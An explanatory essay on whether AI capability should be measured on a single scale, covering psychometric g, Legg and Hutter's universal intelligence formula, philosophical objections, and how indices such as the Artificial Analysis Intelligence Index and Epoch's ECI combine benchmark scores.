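# Should AI evaluation and standards treat intelligence as a single dimension?

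## What does it mean to treat intelligence as one dimension?

Treating intelligence as one dimension means assuming that all minds or machines can be ranked in a single order from less to more capable, as buildings can be ranked by height. Governments, testing bodies and companies often make this assumption about artificial intelligence (AI) when they describe a system's capability with one number. For example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had examined up to then. CAISI (2026) concluded in May that the model lagged the frontier, meaning the leading American models, by about eight months.

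Describing the gap between models as a lag in months assumes that capability can be measured on a single scale. CAISI tested the models in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, weighted the five areas equally, and used a statistical method from exam scoring to give each model one capability level. DeepSeek V4 Pro was roughly level with GPT-5, an OpenAI model then about eight months old. The gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, varies a good deal by area. Both solved 96% of the problems from one mathematics competition, though scores so close to 100% can hide a difference. On a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro an estimated 32%.

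The lag can also differ by area for the same model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared another Chinese model, released in June, with earlier American models. Overall it resembled a model from December 2025, but in cybersecurity it resembled one from February 2026. By November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) was warning that the usual assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer held in cybersecurity.

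### Three separate claims

People who defend or attack a single scale of intelligence often mean different things by it. Some have in mind a *causal claim*, that a single underlying ability produces performance on different tasks. Others mean only a *summary claim*, that one number describes a system's scores with little loss of information. A regulator or a buyer usually needs a *decision claim*, that one number is a sound basis for a rule, a purchase or a warning.

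Suppose a fire brigade tests its recruits on running, lifting and swimming, and finds that recruits who do well on one test usually do well on the others. The brigade can average the results into a fitness score and lose little information, so it accepts the summary claim. It can still reject the causal claim that a single part of the body produces fitness, because heart, muscle and technique all contribute, and people who train one tend to train the rest.

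Whether the decision claim holds depends on the decision. The fitness score may work well for cutting two thousand applicants to two hundred, but it would be a poor way to choose a water rescue diver when the brigade has everyone's swimming times.

The causal claim could also be true while the summary claim is false. A common ability might contribute to every task, but so little to each that one number would miss most of the differences between test-takers. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. A table of scores is enough to decide whether the summary claim holds for the tests in the table. The causal claim needs some account of the mechanism, and the decision claim needs information about outcomes and how much harm mistakes would do.

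Researchers who study human intelligence have long distinguished between a summary of test scores and a cause of them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) calls the statistical regularity in test scores "psychometric *g*" and the mental capacity that would explain it "psychological *g*". Several theories of human intelligence accept that the regularity exists but deny that such a capacity does.

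### What the statistics extract from a table of scores

AI researchers mostly measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. To find out whether several benchmarks, or several school tests, measure something in common, researchers first look at the correlations between scores. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. It is close to 1 when those who score high on one test also score high on the other, close to 0 when the scores are unrelated, and negative when high scores on one go with low scores on the other. When every pair of tests in a set correlates positively, psychologists call this a *positive manifold*.

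The scores below are invented. The five test-takers could be people or AI systems.

| Test-taker | Algebra | Geometry | Vocabulary | Reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 42 | 50 | 46 | 44 |
| B | 61 | 59 | 43 | 45 | 52 |
| C | 62 | 58 | 58 | 62 | 60 |
| D | 61 | 59 | 75 | 77 | 68 |
| E | 78 | 82 | 74 | 70 | 76 |

These scores all correlate positively with one another, a pattern called a positive manifold. Algebra and geometry correlate at 0.97, as do vocabulary and reading. Each mathematics test correlates with each language test at about 0.6.

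Principal component analysis replaces the four columns with a few new ones, called components. It puts the tests on a common scale, and the first component is the weighted sum of them on which the test-takers differ most. In this table the four weights are equal, so the first component orders the test-takers exactly as their averages do. It accounts for 79% of the variance, a measure of how widely scores spread. The second component is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. Here it is mathematics minus language, with B at one end and D at the other, and it accounts for another 20%.

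Factor analysis has a similar purpose but starts from a model of how the scores arise. In the simplest version, each test score is the sum of a weighted factor common to all the tests and a remainder specific to that test, which includes measurement error. The weight is called the test's *loading*. The *general factor* is the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of what many test scores share. In human testing, psychologists call it *g*.

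Under the one-factor model, tests share nothing except the common factor, so the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. For four tests with loadings *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, multiplying the correlation of one pair by that of the other pair should therefore give *abcd*, however the tests are paired. In the invented table, pairing algebra with geometry and vocabulary with reading gives a product above 0.9, while pairing algebra with vocabulary and geometry with reading gives about 0.33, so one factor is too few. An analyst could instead posit two abilities, mathematical and verbal, that correlate at about 0.6, or one general factor with two narrower factors below it. Both descriptions reproduce the same correlations, so the table gives no reason to prefer either.

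The table also shows that the summary claim can hold when the decision claim fails. A single number that captures 79% of the variance is a respectable summary. But B, C and D have the same total in mathematics, while their averages range from 52 to 68. Anyone who used the average to choose a mathematician from those three would pick D for no good reason.

This arithmetic doesn't show what the tests measure. That is a matter of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. An arithmetic test full of long word problems partly measures reading. If every test in a set relies on reading, the scores will correlate for that reason alone, and an analyst may mistake the resulting factor for general intelligence. The choice of tests also affects the result. V4 Pro was about two months behind the American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to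 publish, but eight months behind on a set of tests that CAISI had fixed in advance. Both figures summarise real scores, so choosing between them means asking which tests better represent the capability in question.

### The argument over human intelligence

The English psychologist Charles Spearman began the debate in 1904. He compared children's results in Classics, French, English, mathematics, music and telling musical pitches apart, and found that all correlated positively, from 0.40 for pitch and music to 0.83 for Classics and French. Spearman inferred that every kind of mental work uses a general ability and an ability specific to the task. He later described the general ability as a mental energy, which is a causal claim.

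The positive manifold has held up very well since then, in many populations and with many sets of tests, but Spearman's two-part theory has not. Cyril Burt and others found pairs of tests that correlated far more strongly than one common factor allowed, as the two mathematics tests do in the invented table. By 1927 Spearman had reluctantly accepted that some factors were broader than a single test but narrower than the general factor.

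Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary of Spearman, accepted the correlations but denied that they revealed a general ability. He supposed that the mind consists of many independent units and that every test draws on a sample of them. If there are 100 unrelated units, and a person's score on each test is the sum of 50 chosen at random, any two tests will share about 25 units and their correlation will be about 25 divided by 50, or 0.5. Ten such tests would show a positive manifold, meaning that they all correlate positively with one another, and their first principal component would account for about 55% of the variance, even though the model includes no general ability.

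Thomson's model proves that a general factor can appear even if people have no general ability, so a strong general factor is weak evidence for the causal claim. The model does not prove that people lack such an ability. More recent theories offer other explanations of how the factor could appear without one. According to process overlap theory, different tests require some of the same mental processes, such as holding attention. In mutualism, abilities help one another grow during childhood, so they end up correlated even if they started out separate. For example, better reading makes it easier to learn mathematics.

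In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone argued that seven primary abilities, including verbal comprehension, spatial reasoning and memory, described test scores better than a single general factor. Other researchers reanalysed his data and found that a general factor fitted them about as well. Thurstone later allowed the abilities in his model to correlate with one another. This weakened his case considerably, because abilities that all correlate positively have a general factor themselves.

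Most psychologists who study test scores now use some kind of hierarchy of abilities. John Carroll proposed one in 1993 after surveying decades of factor-analytic studies, with *g*, the general factor, at the top, broad abilities in the middle and many narrow skills at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems) and crystallized knowledge (what a person has learned). Raymond Cattell had distinguished these two abilities decades earlier, and he and his student John Horn had expanded them into a longer list with no general factor above it. Later psychologists merged the two schemes into Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which some AI researchers now use as a template for testing machines. A hierarchy lets a tester report one number, a handful or dozens from the same data, depending on what the result is for.

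Howard Gardner's 1983 theory of multiple intelligences is much better known outside psychology. Gardner proposed separate linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, interpersonal and intrapersonal intelligences, citing evidence such as the effects of brain injuries and the existence of prodigies. Critics usually say the theory lacks empirical support. Gardner did not derive his list from test scores, and when psychologists measure the more academic of his intelligences, people who are strong in one tend to be strong in the others, as Spearman would have expected. Carroll's broad abilities are also distinct from one another, and they rest on a large body of test data, so the failure of Gardner's theory does not establish a single scale, although it is sometimes taken to do so.

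According to Krakauer, the general factor, measured as the first component, usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in a set of human cognitive tests. General factors extracted from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95, so the result does not depend on one particular choice of tests. The general factor also predicts school attainment, job performance and health. These findings are good evidence for the summary claim about people and for some decision claims, such as the claim that a general test is useful for selecting among many applicants. Even so, roughly half of the variance lies outside the general factor. The findings also add little support for the causal claim, because Thomson's imaginary mind, which has no general ability, produces a first component that also falls in the 40 to 60% range.

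### Why a result about people need not hold for machines

The 40 to 60% figure describes differences between people. It does not mean that half of anyone's mind consists of *g*, and it depends on who takes the tests. In a group that ranges from five-year-olds to adults, scores on almost all the tests will correlate strongly, because older children do better at nearly everything. Scores on the same tests will correlate less strongly among adults of one age.

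A collection of AI models resembles the group of mixed ages. As Krakauer points out, models are not independent draws from a natural population. Developers design each one to improve on its predecessors, so later models do better than early ones on everything, which inflates the correlations between benchmarks. The models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which could make their scores rise together even without a common mechanism. Developers also know the benchmarks and work to raise their models' scores on them, a feedback loop that has no real counterpart in human testing.

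Other differences could lower the correlations. People share a body plan and a long childhood in which many abilities develop side by side, whereas a developer can spend most of a training budget on programming and produce a combination of strengths that would be very rare in a person. Scores on AI benchmarks do tend to rise together, but researchers have to establish this from AI data, and the explanation may differ from the one for people.

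Construct validity does not automatically carry over from people to machines either. The same exam, marked in the same way, may measure one ability in a student and another in a language model. An examiner can usually assume that a student who passes a hard chemistry exam also has a good deal of simpler knowledge and has not read millions of pages of similar questions, but neither assumption is safe for a language model.

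## Are there reasons of principle for or against a single scale?

A test designed for people may measure something else in a machine, so some researchers have looked for a definition of intelligence that applies to any agent, meaning anything that acts in pursuit of goals. Legg and Hutter (2007) produced the best-known one in *Universal Intelligence*. They compared definitions from psychology and AI research and concluded that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this definition into a formula that gives every agent a single number, which makes their work the strongest theoretical case for one scale.

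### A formula for any agent

Legg and Hutter treat every task as an exchange in which an agent acts and its environment sends back an observation and a reward. Almost any game, puzzle or exam fits this pattern. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, then sees the coins and keeps them if the guess was right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. An intelligent player who notices over many rounds that the coins are biased will change the guess.

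An agent's universal intelligence is the sum of its results in all such environments, each multiplied by a weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.
- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that turns the history of signals so far into a choice of the next action. How the agent works inside makes no difference.
- μ (mu) is one environment, and Σ means adding up over all of them. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
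- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight. Each additional bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that needs a program 10 bits longer than another's counts about a thousandth as much.

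The environments cannot all count equally, because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones to reward agents that apply Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, a person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 should say 10, even though a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

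The resulting order agrees with intuition in some simple cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would do badly in most environments other than chess, and chess has little weight because it is only one environment and a fairly complex one. A crude program that records which actions have worked and usually repeats them scores higher, because it does better than chance nearly everywhere.

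No program can calculate K in general, so nobody can compute an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter present the formula as a definition that practical tests might one day approximate. The formula does not depend on the causal claim, since they regard intelligence as the effect of capacities such as planning and learning, and allow that a machine could achieve it through capacities that people lack. It summarises results, as would a formula with any other set of weights. The case for it therefore depends on whether its weights are better.

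### The problem of weights

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer whose language sets all the lengths. Any such machine can run another machine's programs with a translator, which is itself a program, so changing the reference machine changes an environment's complexity by at most the translator's length. Because complexity is an exponent in the environment's weight, a 100-bit translator can change that weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a new reference machine could change the ranking of agents.

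Hutter later helped to prove how different the order could be, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). The paper examines AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which gets the highest possible score under the formula. One proof uses an environment that gives no reward ever again if an agent starts with the same action as AIXI, and the maximum reward forever if it starts with any other. A computer can simulate this environment, so it belongs in the sum. Some reference machines have a language that describes it so briefly that it receives 99.9% of the total weight. With such a machine, AIXI's score falls to 0.001 or less, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

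A similar trick can make almost any agent look highly intelligent. For any agent that a computer could run, there is an environment that behaves normally as long as its occupant acts exactly as that agent would, but gives no further reward after the first deviation. With enough weight on this environment, the agent's score comes arbitrarily close to the maximum, even if the agent does nothing. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

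Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to the ranking of highly capable agents, though they did not prove it. One could also object that nobody would choose the machines in Leike and Hutter's proofs. Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural one. One proposal is to accept only machines that need short translators to and from an agreed reference machine, but somebody still has to choose that reference machine. The rule might not even exclude the rigged machines. Leike and Hutter calculate that a machine strongly biased towards one policy may need only about 10 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the other direction gets longer as the favoured policy gets more complex, so it may also be short if that policy is very simple, such as doing nothing.

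Mathematics alone therefore does not determine the weights, but that does not make all weights equally good. No theorem fixes how much rent should count relative to bread in a measure of inflation, so statisticians look at what households spend. An index that gave saffron 99.9% of the weight would be mathematically sound but useless as a measure of inflation. Weights for AI tasks can likewise be based on a purpose. The drawback is that the score then measures capability for that purpose, and someone with a different purpose can reasonably want a different score.

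### Can a rough ranking survive arbitrary weights?

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) start from nearly the same definition as Legg and Hutter but reach the opposite conclusion. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they describe general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. They accept that systems can have more or less of this ability, but deny that it is a unified capacity or that anyone can reduce it to one quantity without making arbitrary choices.

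Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that to produce a single score, a tester would have to sort cognitive tasks into types, weight the types, measure performance on each and combine the results. If one such scheme gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer. Giving priority to the tasks that people do well would be anthropocentric, because it would play down abilities that people lack, such as detecting electrical fields in water or working out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", better than people in some areas and worse in others. They therefore argue that neither a high IQ score nor a ridiculous mistake proves whether a language model has broad abilities, just as optical illusions do not prove that people lack them.

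Whether Model X and Model Y would produce substantially different rankings depends on the correlations between abilities. Suppose Model X averages scores on ten tests and Model Y averages scores on ten others. If all twenty tests correlate at 0.5, the two averages correlate at about 0.91, so the arbitrary choice between them matters little for a rough ranking. If the tests correlate at only 0.1, the averages correlate at about 0.53, and if the tests are uncorrelated, the averages are too.

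Chilson and Schwitzgebel attach this condition to their own argument, writing that a linear scale sacrifices a huge amount of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". As evidence of weak correlations, they cite differences between animal species and Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences. Gardner's theory fits badly with the finding that people who score well on one kind of test tend to score well on others, and neither source measures how strongly abilities correlate across AI systems. Their case against a rough ranking of AI models therefore depends on data that a philosophical argument cannot provide.

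Some comparisons need no weights. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the example of center field in baseball, which requires running, throwing, hitting and other skills. Every major-league center fielder is far better than the post's author at all of them. A player who is better at every skill has the higher total whatever positive weights a coach chooses.

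This method leaves two systems unranked whenever each is better at something. If ten abilities were unrelated, one of two randomly chosen systems would be better at all ten only about once in 500 comparisons. Such clear wins would be much more common among systems whose abilities rise together. A reader of the Princeton CITP post raised the further difficulty that people know which skills center field requires but have no such list for intelligence. This matters because adding a single ability at which the lower-ranked system is better would leave the two unranked.

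Even so, Chilson and Schwitzgebel make such a comparison themselves when they say that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric". If all plausible weightings agree on a comparison, it doesn't matter that each one is arbitrary. Arbitrary weights do undermine exact scores and close comparisons. CAISI's decision to weight five areas equally affects its estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by eight months much more than it affects the judgement that GPT-5.5 is the stronger model.

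### Animal minds

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a popular argument against a single scale in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 post on his blog, The Technium. If intelligence had one dimension, he wrote, zoologists should be able to rank animals such as an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla, but they have no evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at other things. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

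That conclusion is too strong, because a machine that was better than people at every ability would be smarter on any weighting. The argument about animals establishes only the lack of a measure, because Kelly grants that the animals might share some general intelligence that nobody knows how to measure. A weak relationship between abilities across species also doesn't imply a weak one within a species. A commentary in The New Atlantis endorses Kelly's essay and calls it meaningless to ask whether a dog, a crow or a chimpanzee is the most intelligent, but concedes that people who are good at some cognitive tasks tend to be good at others.

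Leading AI models may be more like members of one species than like a squirrel and an octopus, because developers train them in similar ways on overlapping text. Kelly also argues that a general-purpose mind cannot outperform specialised ones, because engineering always involves trade-offs. That is plausible for systems built with the same resources, but a system with far greater resources can still be better at everything, as a large hospital may be better than a small clinic even at the clinic's speciality.

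### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two prominent figures in AI argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the concept was "complete BS". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality an illusion. His example was chess, which people play poorly compared with machines because they lack the memory to search through enough moves.

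Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. In his view, a general system is one that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and both human brains and large AI models come close to this. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he was more impressed that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

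Two months later, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method works best on every problem. They also reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, because no system with finite resources could do well in all computable environments.

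This last objection fails because a scale can rank agents even if none could reach the top. The formula's weights also shrink so quickly that a finite list of environments accounts for almost all of the total, so an agent can score well without spreading its effort over infinitely many tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues would replace general intelligence with the capacity to learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and to fill in gaps where people are incapable. They would measure this capacity by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. But somebody would still have to decide which tasks are important and how to combine the learning speeds, so the problem of choosing weights remains.

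Neither side's position settles whether a single scale is possible. If Hassabis is right that a brain and a large AI model could in theory learn the same things, that gives no reason to rank one above the other. Any ranking would have to come from differences in time, memory and data, which he sets aside. If LeCun is right that people are specialised, we can still rank people and machines on a set of tasks that both attempt, as he does with chess.

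### Realists and pluralists

Disagreements like this one often come from unstated beliefs about what intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes two such beliefs. Realists hold that intelligence is one universal process, the same in every system, that science can discover it, and that researchers can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists reject these claims. They hold that intelligence consists of many processes that have no common measure and make sense only in their own settings, so comparing the intelligence of different systems is impossible or meaningless.

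The navigation of desert ants illustrates the dispute. An ant finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled. This works well in a featureless desert but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are a better guide. A realist can say that the ant and a forest animal have different solutions to the same problem of planning a path. A pluralist replies that "path planning" is a category that human observers impose on two kinds of behaviour. It is hard to think of an experiment that would settle the matter.

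People can also combine parts of the two views. A researcher might believe in one universal process but test each domain separately, because nobody has a workable universal measure yet. Another might believe in many forms of intelligence and try to break each one down into algorithms. Oldenburg and colleagues note that different systems might be optimal under different limits on resources, so realism doesn't require a single ranking of all systems. They count Legg and Hutter among the realists because the formula adds up results from very different environments. The label fits only in part, because Legg and Hutter say they do not care what happens inside an agent.

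Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with full pluralism. If every strategy that succeeds in its own setting counts as intelligent, then so does nearly every species that has survived, and the word becomes "analytically vacuous". They suggest that other properties would then be more useful, including a system's efficiency and how dangerous it is to other agents. Regulators would lose little by this change, because danger is much closer to what they need to know about.

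### Measuring generality instead

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose in *On the Measure of a Model* that AI evaluation should stop trying to measure intelligence. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: generality, that a system should perform well on many tasks; stability, that a fixed set of tasks represents what matters; and realism, that a real capacity called intelligence produces the results. They argue that evaluation needs only generality.

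They illustrate this with three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot across all three sports, and it learns skills that transfer between them. The second assumes that handball and badminton are enough, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and cannot find one that satisfies the conflicting demands of the three sports. The story shows that an engineer can aim for breadth without believing in a hidden capacity, but it doesn't show that no such capacity exists, because the conflict between the sports is assumed.

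Dhar and colleagues first define generality as a system's expected performance over a distribution of tasks. Somebody has to choose this distribution, just as somebody has to choose the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula. They note that an average can hide important differences, since one system may fail on trivial tasks while another with the same average fails only on the hardest. They therefore plot success against difficulty and calculate the spread of the resulting curve. Their second definition of generality is 1 divided by this spread, so generality is high when a system solves nearly all tasks up to some level of difficulty and few beyond it.

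This number cannot rank systems by capability. Suppose one system solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, while another solves every task up to difficulty 10. The spreads are about 0.29 and 9.1, so the generality scores are about 3.5 and 0.11. The second system can do everything the first can and much more, yet its score is about a thirtieth as high. An evaluator would need at least one more number, for the level of difficulty a system can manage, and a definition of difficulty that works for both machines and people.

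### Why decisions need other evidence

Most of the dispute over whether general intelligence exists concerns the causal claim. Resolving it would not settle policy, though people sometimes expect it to. Oldenburg and colleagues associate realism with regulation based on general capability, and pluralism with separate rules for each application. These opinions may well go together, but neither philosophical view implies the policy associated with it.

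Suppose that an agency can afford to run hacking tests on only five of fifty new AI models. A pluralist could reasonably pick the five with the highest overall scores, if such scores had predicted hacking ability well in the past, and a realist could object that a general capacity explains only part of a model's hacking ability and that missing one dangerous model would be far worse than testing ten harmless ones. To settle the argument, they would need to know how often selecting models by overall score had missed a dangerous one, and how much harm a miss would do.

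## How is an AI system's capability turned into one number?

A *composite index* combines an AI system's scores on several benchmarks into one number. Testing organisations mostly calculate it in one of two ways. Some take a weighted average of the benchmark scores. Others use *item response theory*, a statistical model that places test-takers and tasks on one scale, so that the gap between a test-taker's ability and a task's difficulty predicts the score.

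### A weighted average

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, published version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October. The index combines nine benchmarks, grouped into four blocks that each make up 25% of the score.

| Block | Benchmark | What models have to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Office tasks that end in finished files | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Automate workflows in business software | 5% |
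| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Make changes to real software projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks in a computer terminal | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out research tasks in a terminal | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions (10%) without making things up (5%) | 15% |
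| | HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard exam questions | 10% |

The company multiplies each result by its weight and adds the products. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% on FrontierCode and 68% on HLE-Diamond, which contributed 6.9 and 6.8 points to its total of 58. That was the highest total, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57.

These totals depend on more than the weights. Under the methods described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, a FrontierCode attempt scores zero if it fails any essential check, and a GDP.pdf answer counts only if it meets every criterion. Partial credit would raise both scores, probably more for some models than for others. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which is calculated from wins and losses against other models. Elo ratings have no maximum, so the company has to convert them to the same scale as the percentages, and a different conversion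 would change how much the benchmark counts. The number of questions in a benchmark also affects how much each one counts. CritPt's 40 questions make up 10% of the index, as does accuracy on AA-Omniscience's 3,000 questions, so one physics problem counts as much as 75 factual questions.

A model's total also depends on how much computation it is allowed to use. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its maximum effort setting but 35 at its lowest, which cost about a tenth as much per task.

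Artificial Analysis revises the index often. In June it gave more weight to tasks that a model carries out in many steps by itself. In October it dropped three benchmarks, added two and revised three others. Under version 4.3, the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, was 3 points behind the leader. Under version 5 the gap was 12 points, though the company counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight before its developer had released the weights. The totals can't show whether the new tests exposed a difference that the old ones missed or the new selection happens to suit the leading closed models.

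### When the weights decide the ranking

Suppose model X scores 80 on coding and 50 on knowledge, while model Y scores 60 and 75. With equal weights, Y leads by 67.5 to 65. If coding counts twice as much as knowledge, X leads by 70 to 65. X overtakes Y when coding's share of the total weight passes about 56%, and the scores provide no basis for choosing 50% over 60%.

The ranking at the top of the Artificial Analysis table is at least as sensitive to the weights. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Opus 5.5 on both science benchmarks, by 63% to 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science and 72% to 61% on the physics problems. Doubling the weight of science would probably reverse a one-point lead for Claude Opus 5.5.

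As with the baseball players, two models can be ranked without weights when one is at least as good as the other on every benchmark and better on at least one, but this helps little among the leading models. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on three of the nine benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra on two, and four other models on one each. Each of these six models therefore beats the other five on at least one benchmark, so the order of any two depends on the weights. Even Kimi K3.1 Pro, 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 overall, led on Terminal-Bench 4.0. But only an index that gave most of its weight to terminal tasks would put Kimi ahead, and few buyers would find such an index useful.

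Benchmarks with the same official weight can also differ in how much they affect the ranking, because those on which scores vary more widely have more influence. FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science each count for 15% of the total, but GPT-6 Astra led DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 14 points on FrontierCode and by 50 on Terminal-Bench-Science. FrontierCode therefore accounts for 2.1 of the 25 points between their totals, and Terminal-Bench-Science for 7.5. Testers can correct for this by rescaling the scores to have equal spread, but that is also a decision about weights.

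### Broader benchmarks have less stable rankings

Weights matter more when the tests disagree more. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) measured this by treating a benchmark with several tests as an election, in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates.

Researchers first measured the diversity of seven benchmarks that average scores, meaning how differently the tests in each benchmark rank the models. Diversity is 0 if all the tests agree and 1 if the rankings look random. The researchers then tested how much trivial changes could alter the final ranking. They replaced some of a test's correct answers with random ones, which pulls every model's score towards the level of guesswork. The differences between models shrink, but their order on that test should stay the same. Mathematically, this amounts to reducing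 the test's weight. An algorithm searched for the combination of changes that disturbed the overall ranking most.

SuperGLUE, a set of eight similar language tests, had a diversity of 0.13, and the worst combination reversed the order of 12% of all pairs of models. OpenLLM, a leaderboard that mixed mathematics, science and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst combination reversed 54% of pairs. Across the benchmarks, diversity and the share of reversed pairs had a correlation of 0.96. The correlation was 0.77 when Zhang and Hardt instead measured the largest change in any single model's rank.

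The 54% figure is a worst case, because the algorithm could reduce some tests to a hundredth of their weight or less. When no test could lose more than half its weight, 13% of OpenLLM's pairs changed places, although one model still moved by nearly half the length of the ranking. OpenLLM's figures also cover only its top 100 models out of thousands, and similar models change places easily. Still, a tester who adds very different tests to cover more abilities should expect the ranking to depend more on the weights. If all the tests agreed perfectly, the weights wouldn't matter, but one test would be enough to rank the models.

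Some benchmarks count how often each model beats the others instead of averaging scores, but then adding a new model can change how the existing ones rank against each other. Suppose models A, B and C take nine tests. A beats B on six and C on four, while B beats A on three and C on seven, so A and B tie with ten wins each. If a fourth model is added that loses to A on six tests and to B on all nine, B leads A by 19 wins to 16, although neither model's own results have changed.

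The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the mid-twentieth century that no voting rule based only on rankings can avoid all such problems. Applied to AI, his theorem implies that no rule can do all of the following for every possible set of rankings: prevent a single test from determining the result, rank a model first if it comes first on every test, and keep two models in the same order when a third is added. Researchers have since proposed many other voting rules for benchmarks, and *Beyond Arrow* (2026) lists several. But any new rule must still give up at least one of these conditions, unless the tests' rankings follow some regular pattern.

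### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

- C is the model's capability, the number that Epoch publishes as its ECI.
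- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). It is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, because σ(2) is 0.88. A model that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, because σ(−1) is 0.27. The two models are therefore 3 units apart.

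The formula can also compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose there is an easy test and a hard one, both with a slope of 1. An old model scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. A newer model scores 88% on the easy test, which puts it 2 units above the old one, and 27% on the hard test, which puts that test 1 unit above the newer model. The latest model scores 73% on the hard test, which puts it 1 unit above that test and 4 units above the old model. The formula predicts that it would score about 98% on the easy test.

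This ability to link tests is the builders' main argument for the method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, points out that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months: leading models get nearly everything right, so the scores no longer separate them. Two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, would probably both get almost full marks on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Tracking progress from those early models to o1 and o3 takes a chain of overlapping tests, because no single test could cover the whole range.

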